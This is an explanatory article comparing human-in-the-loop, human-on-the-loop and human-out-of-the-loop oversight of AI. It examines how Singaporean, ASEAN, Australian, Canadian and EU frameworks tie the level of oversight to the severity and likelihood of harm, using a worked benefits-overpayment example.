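# Matching Human Oversight of AI to the Severity and Likelihood of Harm: Human-in-the-Loop, Human-over-the-Loop and Human-out-of-the-Loop

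## The three levels of human oversight and the severity–likelihood matrix

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to approve, watch over or correct what an AI system decides. Any organisation that uses AI to screen job applicants, price loans or check benefit claims has to settle how much of this work to do. Checking every output takes staff time, and checking none lets mistakes through to the people they hurt. Many organisations settle it by rating how bad a wrong decision would be and how likely the harm is, and then choosing one of three arrangements:

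- **Human-in-the-loop (HITL):** no decision takes effect until a person acts to approve it.
- **Human-over-the-loop, also called human-on-the-loop (HOTL):** the AI decides and acts while a person monitors it and can take over or change its settings.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop (HOOTL):** the AI decides and acts, and nobody can override the decision as the system carries it out.

When an organisation picks one of these for a system because of the system's risk, that arrangement is the system's oversight tier.

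### One system, run three ways

Imagine an agency that pays income support. Every month its software compares the income claimants declared with the wages their employers reported, and flags people who seem to have received too much. It calculates what each person owes and proposes recovering it from future payments. One claimant, Dana, works irregular shifts. Her employer reported two months of wages in a single month, so the software calculates a €600 overpayment that never happened.

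Under HITL, Dana's file goes to a caseworker, who looks at the flag and approves, amends or rejects the debt. Nothing happens to Dana before then. If the caseworker is ill for a fortnight, the file waits and Dana's benefit arrives in full. (So does the benefit of somebody who really was overpaid.)

Under HOTL, the software sends Dana a letter and schedules the first deduction for ten days later. A supervisor has a screen listing the month's debts and can cancel one, pause the whole run or raise the threshold for a flag. If the supervisor does nothing, the deduction goes ahead.

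Under HOOTL, the software sets the debt and cuts the payment in one overnight run, and no member of staff can stop it in time. Dana finds out from her bank balance, and her only remedy is to appeal.

The clearest test for telling HITL from HOTL is what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026) base their definitions on this test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. They call the approving caseworker a "gate" and the supervisor a "switch". When an agency is short of staff, cases that need a caseworker's approval pile up, whereas a system that only has a supervisor keeps issuing debts that nobody has checked.

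Neither word describes how well the person does the job. A caseworker who clears three hundred files in a morning is still a gate, and may well be showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a gate people routinely pass supplies no oversight. A supervisor who reads Dana's entry carefully and lets it stand does not change that debt, but Baum and Laux still see some value in the watching, because the supervisor would have stopped a debt that looked wrong.

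Timing matters too. If the supervisor reads a log every Friday and the deductions went out on Wednesday, the supervisor can fix the settings for next month, but Dana has already lost the money. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous oversight. In synchronous oversight, the person can still change the decision at hand. They add an anticipatory kind, in which people set limits before the system runs, such as a rule that no deduction may exceed a tenth of a payment. The Friday review would be synchronous, despite the delay, if the agency held all deductions until then.

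A single system can also fall into several tiers at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks a route the driver may override, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. Similarly, even when a caseworker approves every debt, the agency's software flags claimants without human involvement, and the caseworker never sees those it passed over. Describing a system as human-in-the-loop is therefore incomplete without naming the decision the label applies to.

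### Severity, likelihood and the grid

Severity is how bad the harm is if the AI's decision is wrong. A false €600 debt would irritate a claimant with savings, but it could cause Dana to miss her rent.

Likelihood, which some frameworks call "probability", is how probable that harm is. Suppose the software flags 2,000 people a month and gets one in twenty wrong. Each flagged person then has a 5% chance of facing a false debt, and the agency can expect about a hundred false debts a month. An assessor could call the first figure low and the second high, even though both describe the same software. The likelihood of harm can also differ from the error rate, because a wrong decision falls short of a harm if the claimant spots it and gets it cancelled before any money moves.

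Reversibility is whether a harm can be undone, and how fast. The agency can refund €600 within a week of finding the mistake, but it cannot give Dana back her flat once the landlord has let it to someone else.

A risk matrix is a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other, whose cells carry a risk rating or a required measure. The smallest useful version has four cells. Here are three decisions that the imaginary agency might hand to software:

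| | Low likelihood of harm | High likelihood of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **High severity** | Stopping all payments because a register lists the claimant as dead | Cutting payments to recover a calculated debt |
| **Low severity** | (none of the three) | Sending a reminder to update declared income |

Many people will get the reminder unnecessarily, but dealing with it takes a couple of minutes, and few agencies would pay someone to approve each one, so HOOTL looks fine. The calculated debts are often wrong and do real harm when they are, which is the usual case for HITL. The death register is harder to place because its entries are almost always right, but a living person listed by mistake loses their whole income in a day. The agency could have someone approve each decision to stop payments, which is affordable if there are few of them, or it could give a supervisor a few days to cancel.

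The severity–likelihood matrix sorts decisions by how severe and how likely the harm is, but it doesn't determine the level of human oversight for each one. Someone has to write a separate rule that assigns a level to each cell, and decide where "low" ends and "high" begins. Two agencies could therefore agree on every fact in the matrix and still choose different levels of oversight.

### Where the terms came from

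The idea of grading control between a person and a computer comes from underwater engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people could control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, with a computer doing part of the work. Fully autonomous machines were out of reach, so they proposed levels of automation to get some of the same benefit. Their table ran to three pages, but most people know it in a ten-line version, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reprint in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

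Baum and Laux put the border between HITL and HOTL between levels 5 and 6, where the human goes from having to approve an action to only being able to stop it. They object that the scale treats this change as just another step. By the same reasoning, HOOTL would begin at level 7, because people learn of the computer's action only after it has happened.

Johnson and colleagues object that later researchers stretched Sheridan and Verplank's table, which was written for "a single elemental decisive step", to cover whole activities. The levels also do not reliably run from less machine power to more. A computer that only narrows the options to a few is at level 3, but if the person cannot otherwise learn what the options were, it is not obvious whether the person or the computer holds the power. The caseworker who sees only flagged files is in roughly this position.

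The loop itself seems to come from the same engineering tradition. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) identifies an early drawing by Sheridan and co-workers as perhaps one of the first. In it, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to the machinery, and an extended circuit brings in a human operator. This is a real loop because the path returns to where it began. In Dana's case, wage data come in from employers and a letter goes out to Dana, with no path back. *Humanwashing* concludes that the loop is a poor metaphor for decision systems, and that merely mentioning a "human in the loop" lets organisations make a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. The criticism of the metaphor is reasonable, but the test of what happens when the person does nothing still works, because it does not require a loop.

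By 2012, people debating autonomous weapons were distinguishing between humans in, on and out of the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (in), those that fire under an operator who can override them (on), and those that fire with no human input (out). It also quoted a US Air Force forecast that people would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than in it. Two days after the report came out, on 21 November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued a directive that Human Rights Watch (2013) described as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. A separate Human Rights Watch briefing (2013) matched "human-on-the-loop weapon" to the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", and noted that the directive's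 broader term "autonomous weapon system" covered both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

*Losing Humanity* counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was formally on the loop but the supervision was too limited to matter. One of its examples of doubtful supervision was a US system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. According to the writer Peter Singer, the operator had half a second to override it. The same standard applies well to offices, where a supervisor with ten minutes to check 2,000 debts can override the system's decisions but has too little time to review them properly.

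Civilian guidance adopted the terms in 2019. That January, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) released a voluntary framework for organisations, with all three tiers and a matrix for choosing between them. A second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), followed a year later. The European Commission's expert group on AI also published ethics guidelines in 2019, but these list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. Human-in-command, in the definition reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, is the ability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and to decide when and how to use it. In the benefits agency, this would be the director who can decide against using the software at all. A director can have that power whichever way the software handles Dana's file, so human-in-command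 is not a fourth tier.

### Why the same term can describe different arrangements

Readers should check how these documents define their terms before comparing their advice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to three sources. In aviation, it means a user who prevents unintended harm, and in the weapons debate, a person who authorises a serious action. In machine learning, it covers people whose input trains the model. A contractor who labels old claims as training data is in the loop in this last sense, but will never work on Dana's case.

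PDPC uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" interchangeably for a person who monitors the system and can take control when something unexpected happens. A reader could easily take "over" to mean someone further removed, such as a manager who sets a target error rate and reads monthly totals. If that manager is the only oversight, Dana's deduction counts as HOOTL in PDPC's sense, because nobody could have stepped in.

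The European group's definition of HITL is looser than the gate. It refers to the *capability* for human intervention in every decision cycle, which the group thought "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. A ten-day veto window on every debt gives a supervisor that capability, so it could count as HITL under the European definition and HOTL under Singapore's.

Specialists disagree on how to classify a compulsory yes-or-no sign-off. Baum and Laux count it as HITL, even when it is routine, because nothing happens without it. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) instead consider how far the person can shape the result. If the person can only approve or stop the machine's answer, they call this trivial monitoring and class it with HOTL. Someone who chooses among several answers has a real part in the decision. Both tests are useful for the caseworker's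 role. Whether the decision needs a sign-off determines if Dana's money is safe while the file waits, and how far the caseworker can shape the result determines if they can correct €600 to €40 or only approve or stop the figure. PDPC illustrates over-the-loop oversight with a driver picking from several routes suggested by satellite navigation, but for Chiodo and colleagues that choice goes beyond monitoring and puts a human at the end of the loop.

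Some definitions limit a level of oversight to systems with a certain level of risk, but the risk rating should determine how much oversight a system needs. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) defines HOTL as human supervision of AI systems with low risk. An agency that adopts this definition cannot ask whether HOTL is enough for a high-risk system, because the definition excludes high-risk systems.

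Under PDPC's definition of HOOTL, nobody oversees the execution of the decision and the AI has full control "without the option of human override". A person can still review the decision afterwards. Dana can appeal, and an official or a tribunal can cancel the debt and order a refund. The system is still HOOTL, because the deduction went through before anyone could stop it. The appeal does affect how reversible the harm is, and PDPC lists reversibility and people's ability to obtain recourse among the further factors an organisation may weigh when it chooses a tier.

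## How published matrices assign a level of oversight

PDPC's 2020 framework has five steps. An organisation states its objective for using AI, defines the harm, rates the harm's probability and severity, chooses a tier of oversight, and reviews that choice regularly. PDPC wrote the framework for businesses but encourages public agencies to adapt it.

### Singapore's five steps

The organisation starts by writing down what the AI is for. PDPC gives commercial examples such as more consistent decisions, lower costs or a new product feature. The organisation then weighs that objective against the risks, guided by its own values and by the norms of the places where it operates. For example, an advertisement for gaming may be acceptable in one country but not another. If a planned use conflicts with the organisation's values, PDPC wants it to decide consciously whether to go ahead and to record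 the reason.

The next step is to define the harm. PDPC leaves this to the organisation because harms vary widely, from wrong diagnoses at a hospital to bad recommendations at a clothing shop. Some harms appear only when many people use the same system. If enough investors follow one stock-picking algorithm, they may all trade at once and make the market more volatile. The definition affects how severe the harm appears. If Dana's agency counts only the money wrongly taken, the harm is a €600 loss, but if it also counts what happens to people who lose the money, the harm may include eviction.

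The organisation then rates probability and severity as high or low. PDPC sets no cut-offs for either, because the calculation varies by sector.

PDPC provides a four-cell grid for choosing a tier, but each cell contains only a description of its position, such as "high severity, low probability", and no tier. PDPC places a tier on the grid only once, in a worked example about an online shop that wants to automate its food recommendations. The harm is a recommendation that doesn't match what the customer wants. PDPC thinks the severity may be low, because the customer still decides whether to buy, and that the probability could be high or low depending on how good the system is. It concludes that the shop can use HOOTL, so the choice in this example depends only on severity. PDPC calls this a simple illustration and suggests trying the method on harder cases, but it doesn't assign a tier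 to either high-severity cell.

A companion leaflet, PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, comes closer to a rule. It places the tiers on a single scale of severity and probability, with HOOTL at the low end, HOTL in the middle and HITL at the high end. This works when severity and probability rise together. It helps less with the death register, where harm is severe but unlikely, because a single scale has no obvious place for that combination.

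PDPC also says that an organisation may consider factors besides severity and probability, including whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether people can reverse it or obtain recourse, and whether it is feasible or meaningful to involve a human at all. PDPC considers HITL unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. Feasibility can therefore conflict with the level of oversight the matrix suggests. A driverless car can kill someone, which points to close oversight, but it moves too fast for anyone to approve each manoeuvre. PDPC doesn't rank the factors. For safety-critical systems, it advises organisations to let a person take control, with enough information to make meaningful decisions, or to shut the system down safely where human control is impossible.

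Finally, the organisation repeats the exercise. The shop, for example, regularly rates the harm again, partly because social norms change. PDPC suggests keeping a written risk assessment, which also helps the organisation answer challenges from customers and regulators.

### How four companies chose

Grab, a Singapore company that offers ride-hailing, uses software that allocates more than 5,000 trips a minute. Even at ten seconds per trip, checking them all would take over 800 reviewers working at once. Grab also judged that a poor allocation often does little or no harm to life, so it chose HOOTL and keeps reviewing the model's performance. Because the speed of the decisions and their low risk to life both favoured HOOTL, the case offers little guidance to an organisation whose decisions are just as fast but more dangerous. Harm to life is also a narrow test, since a driver who keeps getting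 poor trips loses income.

Suade Labs sells software that helps financial institutions analyse regulation and produce the reports it requires. It chose HITL for the results, because interpreting them takes legal or policy knowledge and a wrong suggestion could leave a client in breach of the rules. It chose HOTL for tuning the model. By default, the model errs towards false positives (flagging something that doesn't matter) rather than false negatives (missing something that does). Some users prefer the reverse, so Suade keeps the setting adjustable. The product therefore has two levels of oversight, much like the car in Baum and Laux's example.

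DBS Bank's case comes from PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, a companion to the framework. DBS already had a conventional system that flagged possible money laundering, and staff were spending time on false alarms. The bank added an AI model that estimates how likely each alert is to be false. Nobody reviews an alert that the model rates as very likely false. Staff review the others, and those with a high risk rating get a detailed review.

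DBS calls this HOTL, and considered the severity–probability matrix when choosing it. The classification is less clear when we ask what happens if the person does nothing. Nobody reviews an alert that the model confidently dismisses, so it is hard to see what would prompt anyone to step in. For those alerts, the arrangement looks close to HOOTL. In effect, DBS sets the amount of human work for each alert, using the model's confidence as a rating of likelihood. This saves considerable time, but any alerts the model confidently dismisses by mistake go unreviewed. DBS did validate the model by running it alongside the old system on about 4,600 alerts from roughly 2,500 customers, which should have exposed some of these mistakes.

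Callsign, a London company that authenticates users' identities, decides the level of human involvement with each client. A bank might want less human intervention for corporate customers than for retail ones, because wrongly interrupting a corporate transaction could have serious consequences. Operating costs and customer satisfaction can also lead a client to choose less intervention. The grid has no axis for harm caused by oversight itself, so a company that follows Callsign's reasoning could choose less oversight than the severity of a fraud would suggest.

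### ASEAN fills in the cells

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) reused Singapore's grid, with the same labels in the four cells, in its regional guide to AI governance and ethics (ASEAN, 2024). The guide also repeats PDPC's further factors, including the examples of high-speed trading and driverless vehicles. Privacy World, a blog on privacy law, reports that ASEAN adapted its risk assessment template from Singapore's framework as well.

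ASEAN also asks how many people the system could affect, and it gives a rule for matching oversight to risk, which Singapore's grid lacks. Systems with low severity and low probability of harm may run with minimal human intervention. Medium-risk systems need either full or supervisory human control, depending on the system and the industry. High-risk systems need tight human control, and ASEAN generally recommends human-in-the-loop oversight where severity and probability are both high.

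However, these bands don't fit the grid. ASEAN defines high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability, which covers three of the four cells. Minimal risk takes the fourth, so no cell is left for medium. Taken literally, the definition would also class the benefits agency's reminders as high risk, because they are often unnecessary, even though they do little harm. The same would be true of recommendation algorithms, which often make poor suggestions, yet ASEAN uses one as its example of HOOTL. ASEAN probably meant medium risk to cover the two cells where only severity or only probability is high. In that case, the agency could choose between HITL and HOTL for the death register, the same choice the previous section left open.

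ASEAN also suggests considering whether the AI's output is the only input to a decision or one of many. A caseworker who has Dana's payslips and her explanation can more easily disagree with the software's figure than a caseworker who has only the figure.

### Australia's five-by-five matrix

Australia's federal government uses a finer grid for its own AI. The one in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI* has five levels of likelihood, from rare to almost certain, and five of consequence, its term for severity. For each level of consequence, this table shows which likelihoods lead to a low, medium or high rating:

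| Consequence | Low rating | Medium rating | High rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Rare to possible | Likely or almost certain | – |
| Minor | Rare or unlikely | Possible to almost certain | – |
| Moderate | Rare | Unlikely to likely | Almost certain |
| Major | – | Rare or unlikely | Possible to almost certain |
| Severe | – | Rare | Unlikely to almost certain |

A severe harm never rates low, however improbable it is. It rates medium if rare and high if unlikely, so an assessor's choice between those two words can matter a lot. An insignificant harm that is almost certain also rates medium, the same as a rare but severe harm, and critics of risk matrices object to ties of this kind.

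The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* also describes each level of consequence, and the rating depends partly on whether the harm can be reversed. For access to public services, a minor consequence is limited and reversible, while a severe one is widespread, irreversible and ongoing. The table rates discrimination as insignificant if staff find and address it before it causes harm.

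The levels also rise with the number of people affected, which makes them awkward to apply to benefit decisions. Severe harm to individuals or communities means profound harm across "broad segments of the public". Losing her flat would be devastating for Dana, but an assessor who follows that wording could rate a single eviction well below severe. Many of an agency's mistakes will hurt one household at a time, so an assessor needs to decide whether to rate the worst harm to one person or the total harm to everyone affected.

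Australian government departments and other non-corporate Commonwealth entities must assess any AI use covered by the government's policy, according to the Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool*. The Australian Government's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) allows them to use the tool for this assessment.

The pilot version of the tool used risk ratings to decide whether a project needed a full assessment, rather than to assign an oversight tier. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment* lists nine risks for an agency to rate on the grid, among them discrimination, privacy and damage to public confidence. If all nine were low, an official could recommend skipping the full assessment, with an executive's endorsement. If any were medium or high, the agency had to complete a full assessment, change the project enough to bring every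 rating down to low, or drop the project. This process did not determine whether a caseworker had to approve each debt, whereas Canada's scoring ties human involvement to a system's impact level.

Assessors in the pilot were told to take safeguards into account when they rated a risk. Under current guidance, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, they rate the risk before any new safeguards are added, counting only existing standard ones. They choose the higher rating when they are unsure or disagree, and the highest rating in any category becomes the overall rating. A serious risk to the government's reputation can therefore make a project high-risk even if the risk to the public is low.

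Rating the risk before counting new safeguards helps keep human checks in place. Suppose Dana's agency counts the caseworker's check as a safeguard and rates the debts as low-risk because of it. A year later, a manager might see the rating, conclude that low-risk debts don't need a caseworker, and remove the check that made them low-risk. The current guidance mostly prevents this mistake when the check is new. An agency whose caseworkers already check every debt could still make it, because the agency may count those checks as an existing safeguard.

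### Adding influence and detectability

In *AI and Human Oversight*, Laxmiraju Kandikatla and Branislav Radeljić use a grid to get from a rating to a type of oversight. One axis is model influence, the weight the AI's output carries compared with other evidence. The other is decision consequence, which combines severity, probability and detectability (how easily someone could detect an error before it does harm). They adapted the grid from a 2018 engineering standard for computer models of medical devices.

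They work through three examples:

| Use of AI | Model influence | Decision consequence | Risk | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving bank loans | High | High | High | Human-in-command |
| Predicting which students will struggle | High | Medium | Medium-high | HITL |
| Scheduling patients' appointments | Medium | Low | Low-medium | HOTL |

Detectability is a useful addition because an error that is obvious from the file can be just as severe and common as one that leaves no trace. A caseworker who opens Dana's wage record can see two months' pay in one month. If her employer had instead reported the wrong amount, the record would look normal, and the caseworker would probably approve the debt. But Kandikatla and Radeljić give no rule for combining the three parts of decision consequence into one level. They justify the level in their examples by what could go wrong, and never rate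 detectability.

The paper also leaves the level of oversight unclear for medium risk, the rating in three of the matrix's nine cells, because it recommends HITL for medium to medium-high risk and HOTL for low to medium risk. It does not include HOOTL, so a person has to monitor even the appointment system.

The top level is human-in-command, which the previous section treated as a power over the whole system and not a fourth tier. In the loan example, a loan officer or risk manager makes the final decision on each application (HITL) and can also pause the AI if it turns out to be biased (human-in-command). The same paper states elsewhere that credit approval typically requires HITL. It also assigns HITL or human-in-command to a car's collision avoidance, where waiting for a person to confirm could cause the collision. Applying PDPC's question about feasibility would have revealed this problem.

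### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) launched a separate framework on 22 January 2026 for AI agents, which plan a task and carry out its steps, using other software. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as building on the 2020 framework. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which also acts as the PDPC, wrote the new framework and published an expanded version on 20 May and a further update on 5 June.

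An agent might read a database, write an email and make a payment within one task, and these actions carry very different risks. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) still defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact, but it lists five factors for each instead of using a grid. Impact depends on how much error the setting can tolerate, the agent's access to sensitive data, its access to outside systems, the scope of its actions (including whether it can change records or only read them), and whether those actions are reversible. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, exposure to outside systems, and reliance on an outside supplier.

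The organisation then limits the agent's powers before it considers who will supervise. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, making it follow a set procedure where one exists, and having a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers limits that the agent cannot get around. If an agent should never delete records, for example, the organisation should block its access to the delete function, because the agent may fail to follow a written instruction. Such a limit makes a mistake less severe without taking up a reviewer's time.

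IMDA suggests checkpoints that require human approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as approving any purchase above a certain amount. If the approver is unreachable, IMDA advises refusing the action by default.

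If Dana's agency used an agent, it could let the agent read wage records and draft a letter without approval, but require a caseworker to approve sending the letter or scheduling a deduction. The 2020 framework doesn't rule this out, as Suade's case shows, but the 2026 framework makes it the normal way to design oversight. IMDA's reason is that watching everything an agent does becomes unworkable at scale.

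Dayos, a Singapore software company, applied similar reasoning to its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step:

- **Low severity, fully reversible (60% of requests):** the agent handles password resets and access requests itself. The employee who asked confirms the result, no engineer takes part, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
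- **Moderate severity, partly reversible (30%):** the agent diagnoses problems such as failed connections between systems and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it.
- **High severity, limited reversibility (10%):** the agent stays away from security changes and new releases of live software.

HITL, HOTL and HOOTL all assume that the AI does some of the work, so they leave out the option of keeping the agent away from a task. That option seems sensible when a mistake would be hard to undo. Dayos's bottom group is less convincing. The company counts access requests as fully reversible, but cancelling someone's access does not undo what they have already read, and two weeks is a long time to wait for an audit.

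In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, human oversight can weaken after the first approval. By default, the agent can read files without approval but needs permission to edit them or run commands. Permission to edit lasts for one session, but permission to run a command is permanent for that project or command, so later uses can go ahead without human review. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring for suspicious commands and asking for approval again when it finds one. Anyone who calls such a system human-in-the-loop should say how long each approval lasts.

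IMDA also expects organisations to check that their approvers are still paying attention. The May version added two measures, the share of the AI's recommendations that people reject or change (the override rate) and the time they take to respond. IMDA treats a low override rate or a very quick response as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. Either could also mean that the agent is usually right, so an organisation would need to know how many approved actions were wrong.

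### Criteria by framework

The table compares the criteria used in each framework. A dash means the framework does not list the criterion as part of its rating or choice of oversight. The Australian column combines the published grid and consequence table with the pilot's threshold rule.

| Criterion | PDPC (2020) | ASEAN (2024) | Digital Transformation Agency | *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) | IMDA (2026) |
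|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | High or low | High or low | Five levels | Part of decision consequence | Five impact factors |
| Likelihood | High or low | High or low | Five levels | Part of decision consequence | Five likelihood factors |
| Reversibility | Further factor | Further factor, and part of the rating | Part of consequence | – | Impact factor, and a reason for a checkpoint |
| Number of people affected | Considered among group-level risks | Separate question | Part of consequence | – | – |
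| Ease of detecting an error | – | – | Partly, in the lower consequence levels | Part of decision consequence | – |
| Weight of the AI's output in the decision | – | Considered under HITL | – | One axis of the grid | Reflected in the agent's autonomy |
| Feasibility of human involvement | Further factor | Further factor | – | – | Scored in the Dayos case |
| What the rating leads to | HOOTL in the shop example; no tier set for the other cells | HITL when severity and probability are both high; looser rules for the rest | Full assessment if any risk is medium or high | Human-in-command, HITL or HOTL | Limits on the agent, and human approval of chosen actions |

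## How governments set human involvement for high-stakes public decisions

Canada's federal government uses a risk score to set the required level of human involvement, whereas Singapore's grid mostly leaves that decision to the organisation. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect on 1 April 2019, covers systems that make or support an "administrative decision", meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before using such a system, a department fills in a scored questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score sets the system's impact level, from I (little impact) to IV (very high impact), which determines whether a person must make the final decision.

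### Which systems the directive covers

Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, sets management rules for federal departments, and its Secretariat administers the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive applies to about 97 institutions, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers partial as well as full automation, so a department must complete the assessment questionnaire even if a system only gives an officer a score, summary or recommendation and a person signs off on the decision.

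But the directive has large exclusions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is exempt because of its own statute. National security systems are also exempt, although the Secretariat encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they can. Systems that departments built or bought before April 2020 are exempt unless departments change them significantly.

The directive also excludes software that only automates a calculation or applies a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. This exclusion makes sense for an age check but is riskier when money is involved. Dana's agency matches data from two sources to identify people who may owe money, so the directive would probably cover its software. An agency whose software subtracted one figure from another could argue that it was only automating a calculation, even if the software produced the same false €600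 debt.

### How the questionnaire produces a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide dated May 2026, divides the 65 risk questions into six areas:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** |

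The impact questions cover effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances, as well as how long those effects last and whether they are reversible. The data questions include whether the system uses personal information and how many sources it draws on.

A department can earn up to 77 points on another 41 questions about mitigation, the steps it takes to manage the risks. Consultation accounts for 10 of these points. The other 67 are for measures such as testing data for bias, keeping an audit trail, protecting privacy and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

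The department adds up the risk points to get a raw impact score. If it has at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score, and otherwise it deducts nothing. It then divides the result by 169 and reads off the level:

| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Must a person make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| I (little to no impact) | 0–25% | No |
| II (moderate impact) | 26–50% | No |
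| III (high impact) | 51–75% | Yes |
| IV (very high impact) | 76–100% | Yes |

The last column comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Its 2023 version allows decisions at Levels I and II "without direct human involvement". At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat amended the directive in 2025. Its draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the line between Levels II and III but described the human role on each side more fully. At the lower levels, people take part in quality assurance and can override the system's decisions. At the upper levels, they review its output "for accuracy and appropriateness" as well as making the final decision. According to the Secretariat's May 2026 guide, human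 involvement still increases with the level.

Levels III and IV therefore require HITL. The lower levels are harder to classify because the draft sets no deadline for an override. If a supervisor can cancel Dana's debt before the deduction, the system is HOTL. If the department can only refund her afterwards, the system is HOOTL, though it might still satisfy the draft's wording.

The level also affects who authorises the system. In the draft, an assistant deputy minister can approve a system at Level I or II. Level III needs approval from the deputy head, who runs the department, and Level IV needs approval from the Treasury Board. Level I requires no outside expert review, Levels II and III require at least one expert, and Level IV requires at least two.

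### How one mitigation point can remove the human decision

Suppose Dana's agency were a Canadian department and its debt software had a raw score of 90. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so the agency needs 62 mitigation points for the deduction:

| | With 61 mitigation points | With 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 90 | 90 |
| Deduction | None | 13.5 |
| Final score | 90 | 76.5 |
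| Share of 169 | 53% | 45% |
| Impact level | III | II |
| Human final decision | Required | Not required |

With one more mitigation point, the agency no longer needs a caseworker to approve debts. The same happens for any raw score from 87 to 99. A deduction can also move a system from Level IV to Level III, but this matters less for oversight because a person must make the final decision at both levels.

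The deduction does give departments a reason to adopt safeguards, some of which make errors less likely or easier to correct. For example, bias testing could uncover a fault before the system is in use, and a good appeals process could get Dana her money back sooner. But a department also earns points for consulting other officials and completing a privacy assessment, neither of which would do the caseworker's job of catching Dana's false debt before money is taken from her.

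Australia's current guidance mostly prevents a similar mistake by rating a risk before counting new safeguards. Canada could likewise use the raw score to decide on human involvement and apply the deduction only to other requirements, such as who approves the system. Departments would still have an incentive to adopt safeguards, but they couldn't use them to replace the final human decision.

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when many mitigation questions are about its plans, and again before the system goes into production. The second assessment should catch safeguards that the department promised but never built. By then, though, the department may have planned its staffing around Level II, and it would have to find caseworkers late in the project if it lost the deduction.

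### Unknown answers and the weight of severity

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells assessors to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer. In Australia, assessors who are in doubt choose the higher risk rating.

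A few points can change a system's impact level. Some questions in an older version of the form were worth four points, including whether the system used data from several sources. If a system's true score was 88 and the assessor missed four points by not knowing an answer, the result would fall from 52% to just under 50%, and the system would move from Level III to Level II. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* warns that scores from tools like this one can create risks through errors or misinterpretation, especially where documentation is poor.

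Severity also has less influence than the names of the levels suggest. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision would have 60 points, or 36% of the total. That would put it in Level II, which the directive describes as moderate and likely reversible, even though the answers that earned those points would describe very severe and irreversible effects. The system would need another 27 points from the other areas to reach Level III. Many dangerous systems would get those points because they tend to use sensitive data and complicated methods, but a simple program that does a great deal of harm might not. Australia's grid, by contrast, never gives a severe harm a low rating.

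### Categories in place of scores

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists uses that count as high-risk. The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so Dana's agency would not need to calculate a score. It also covers many uses in policing, migration, asylum and the courts. Article 6 exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

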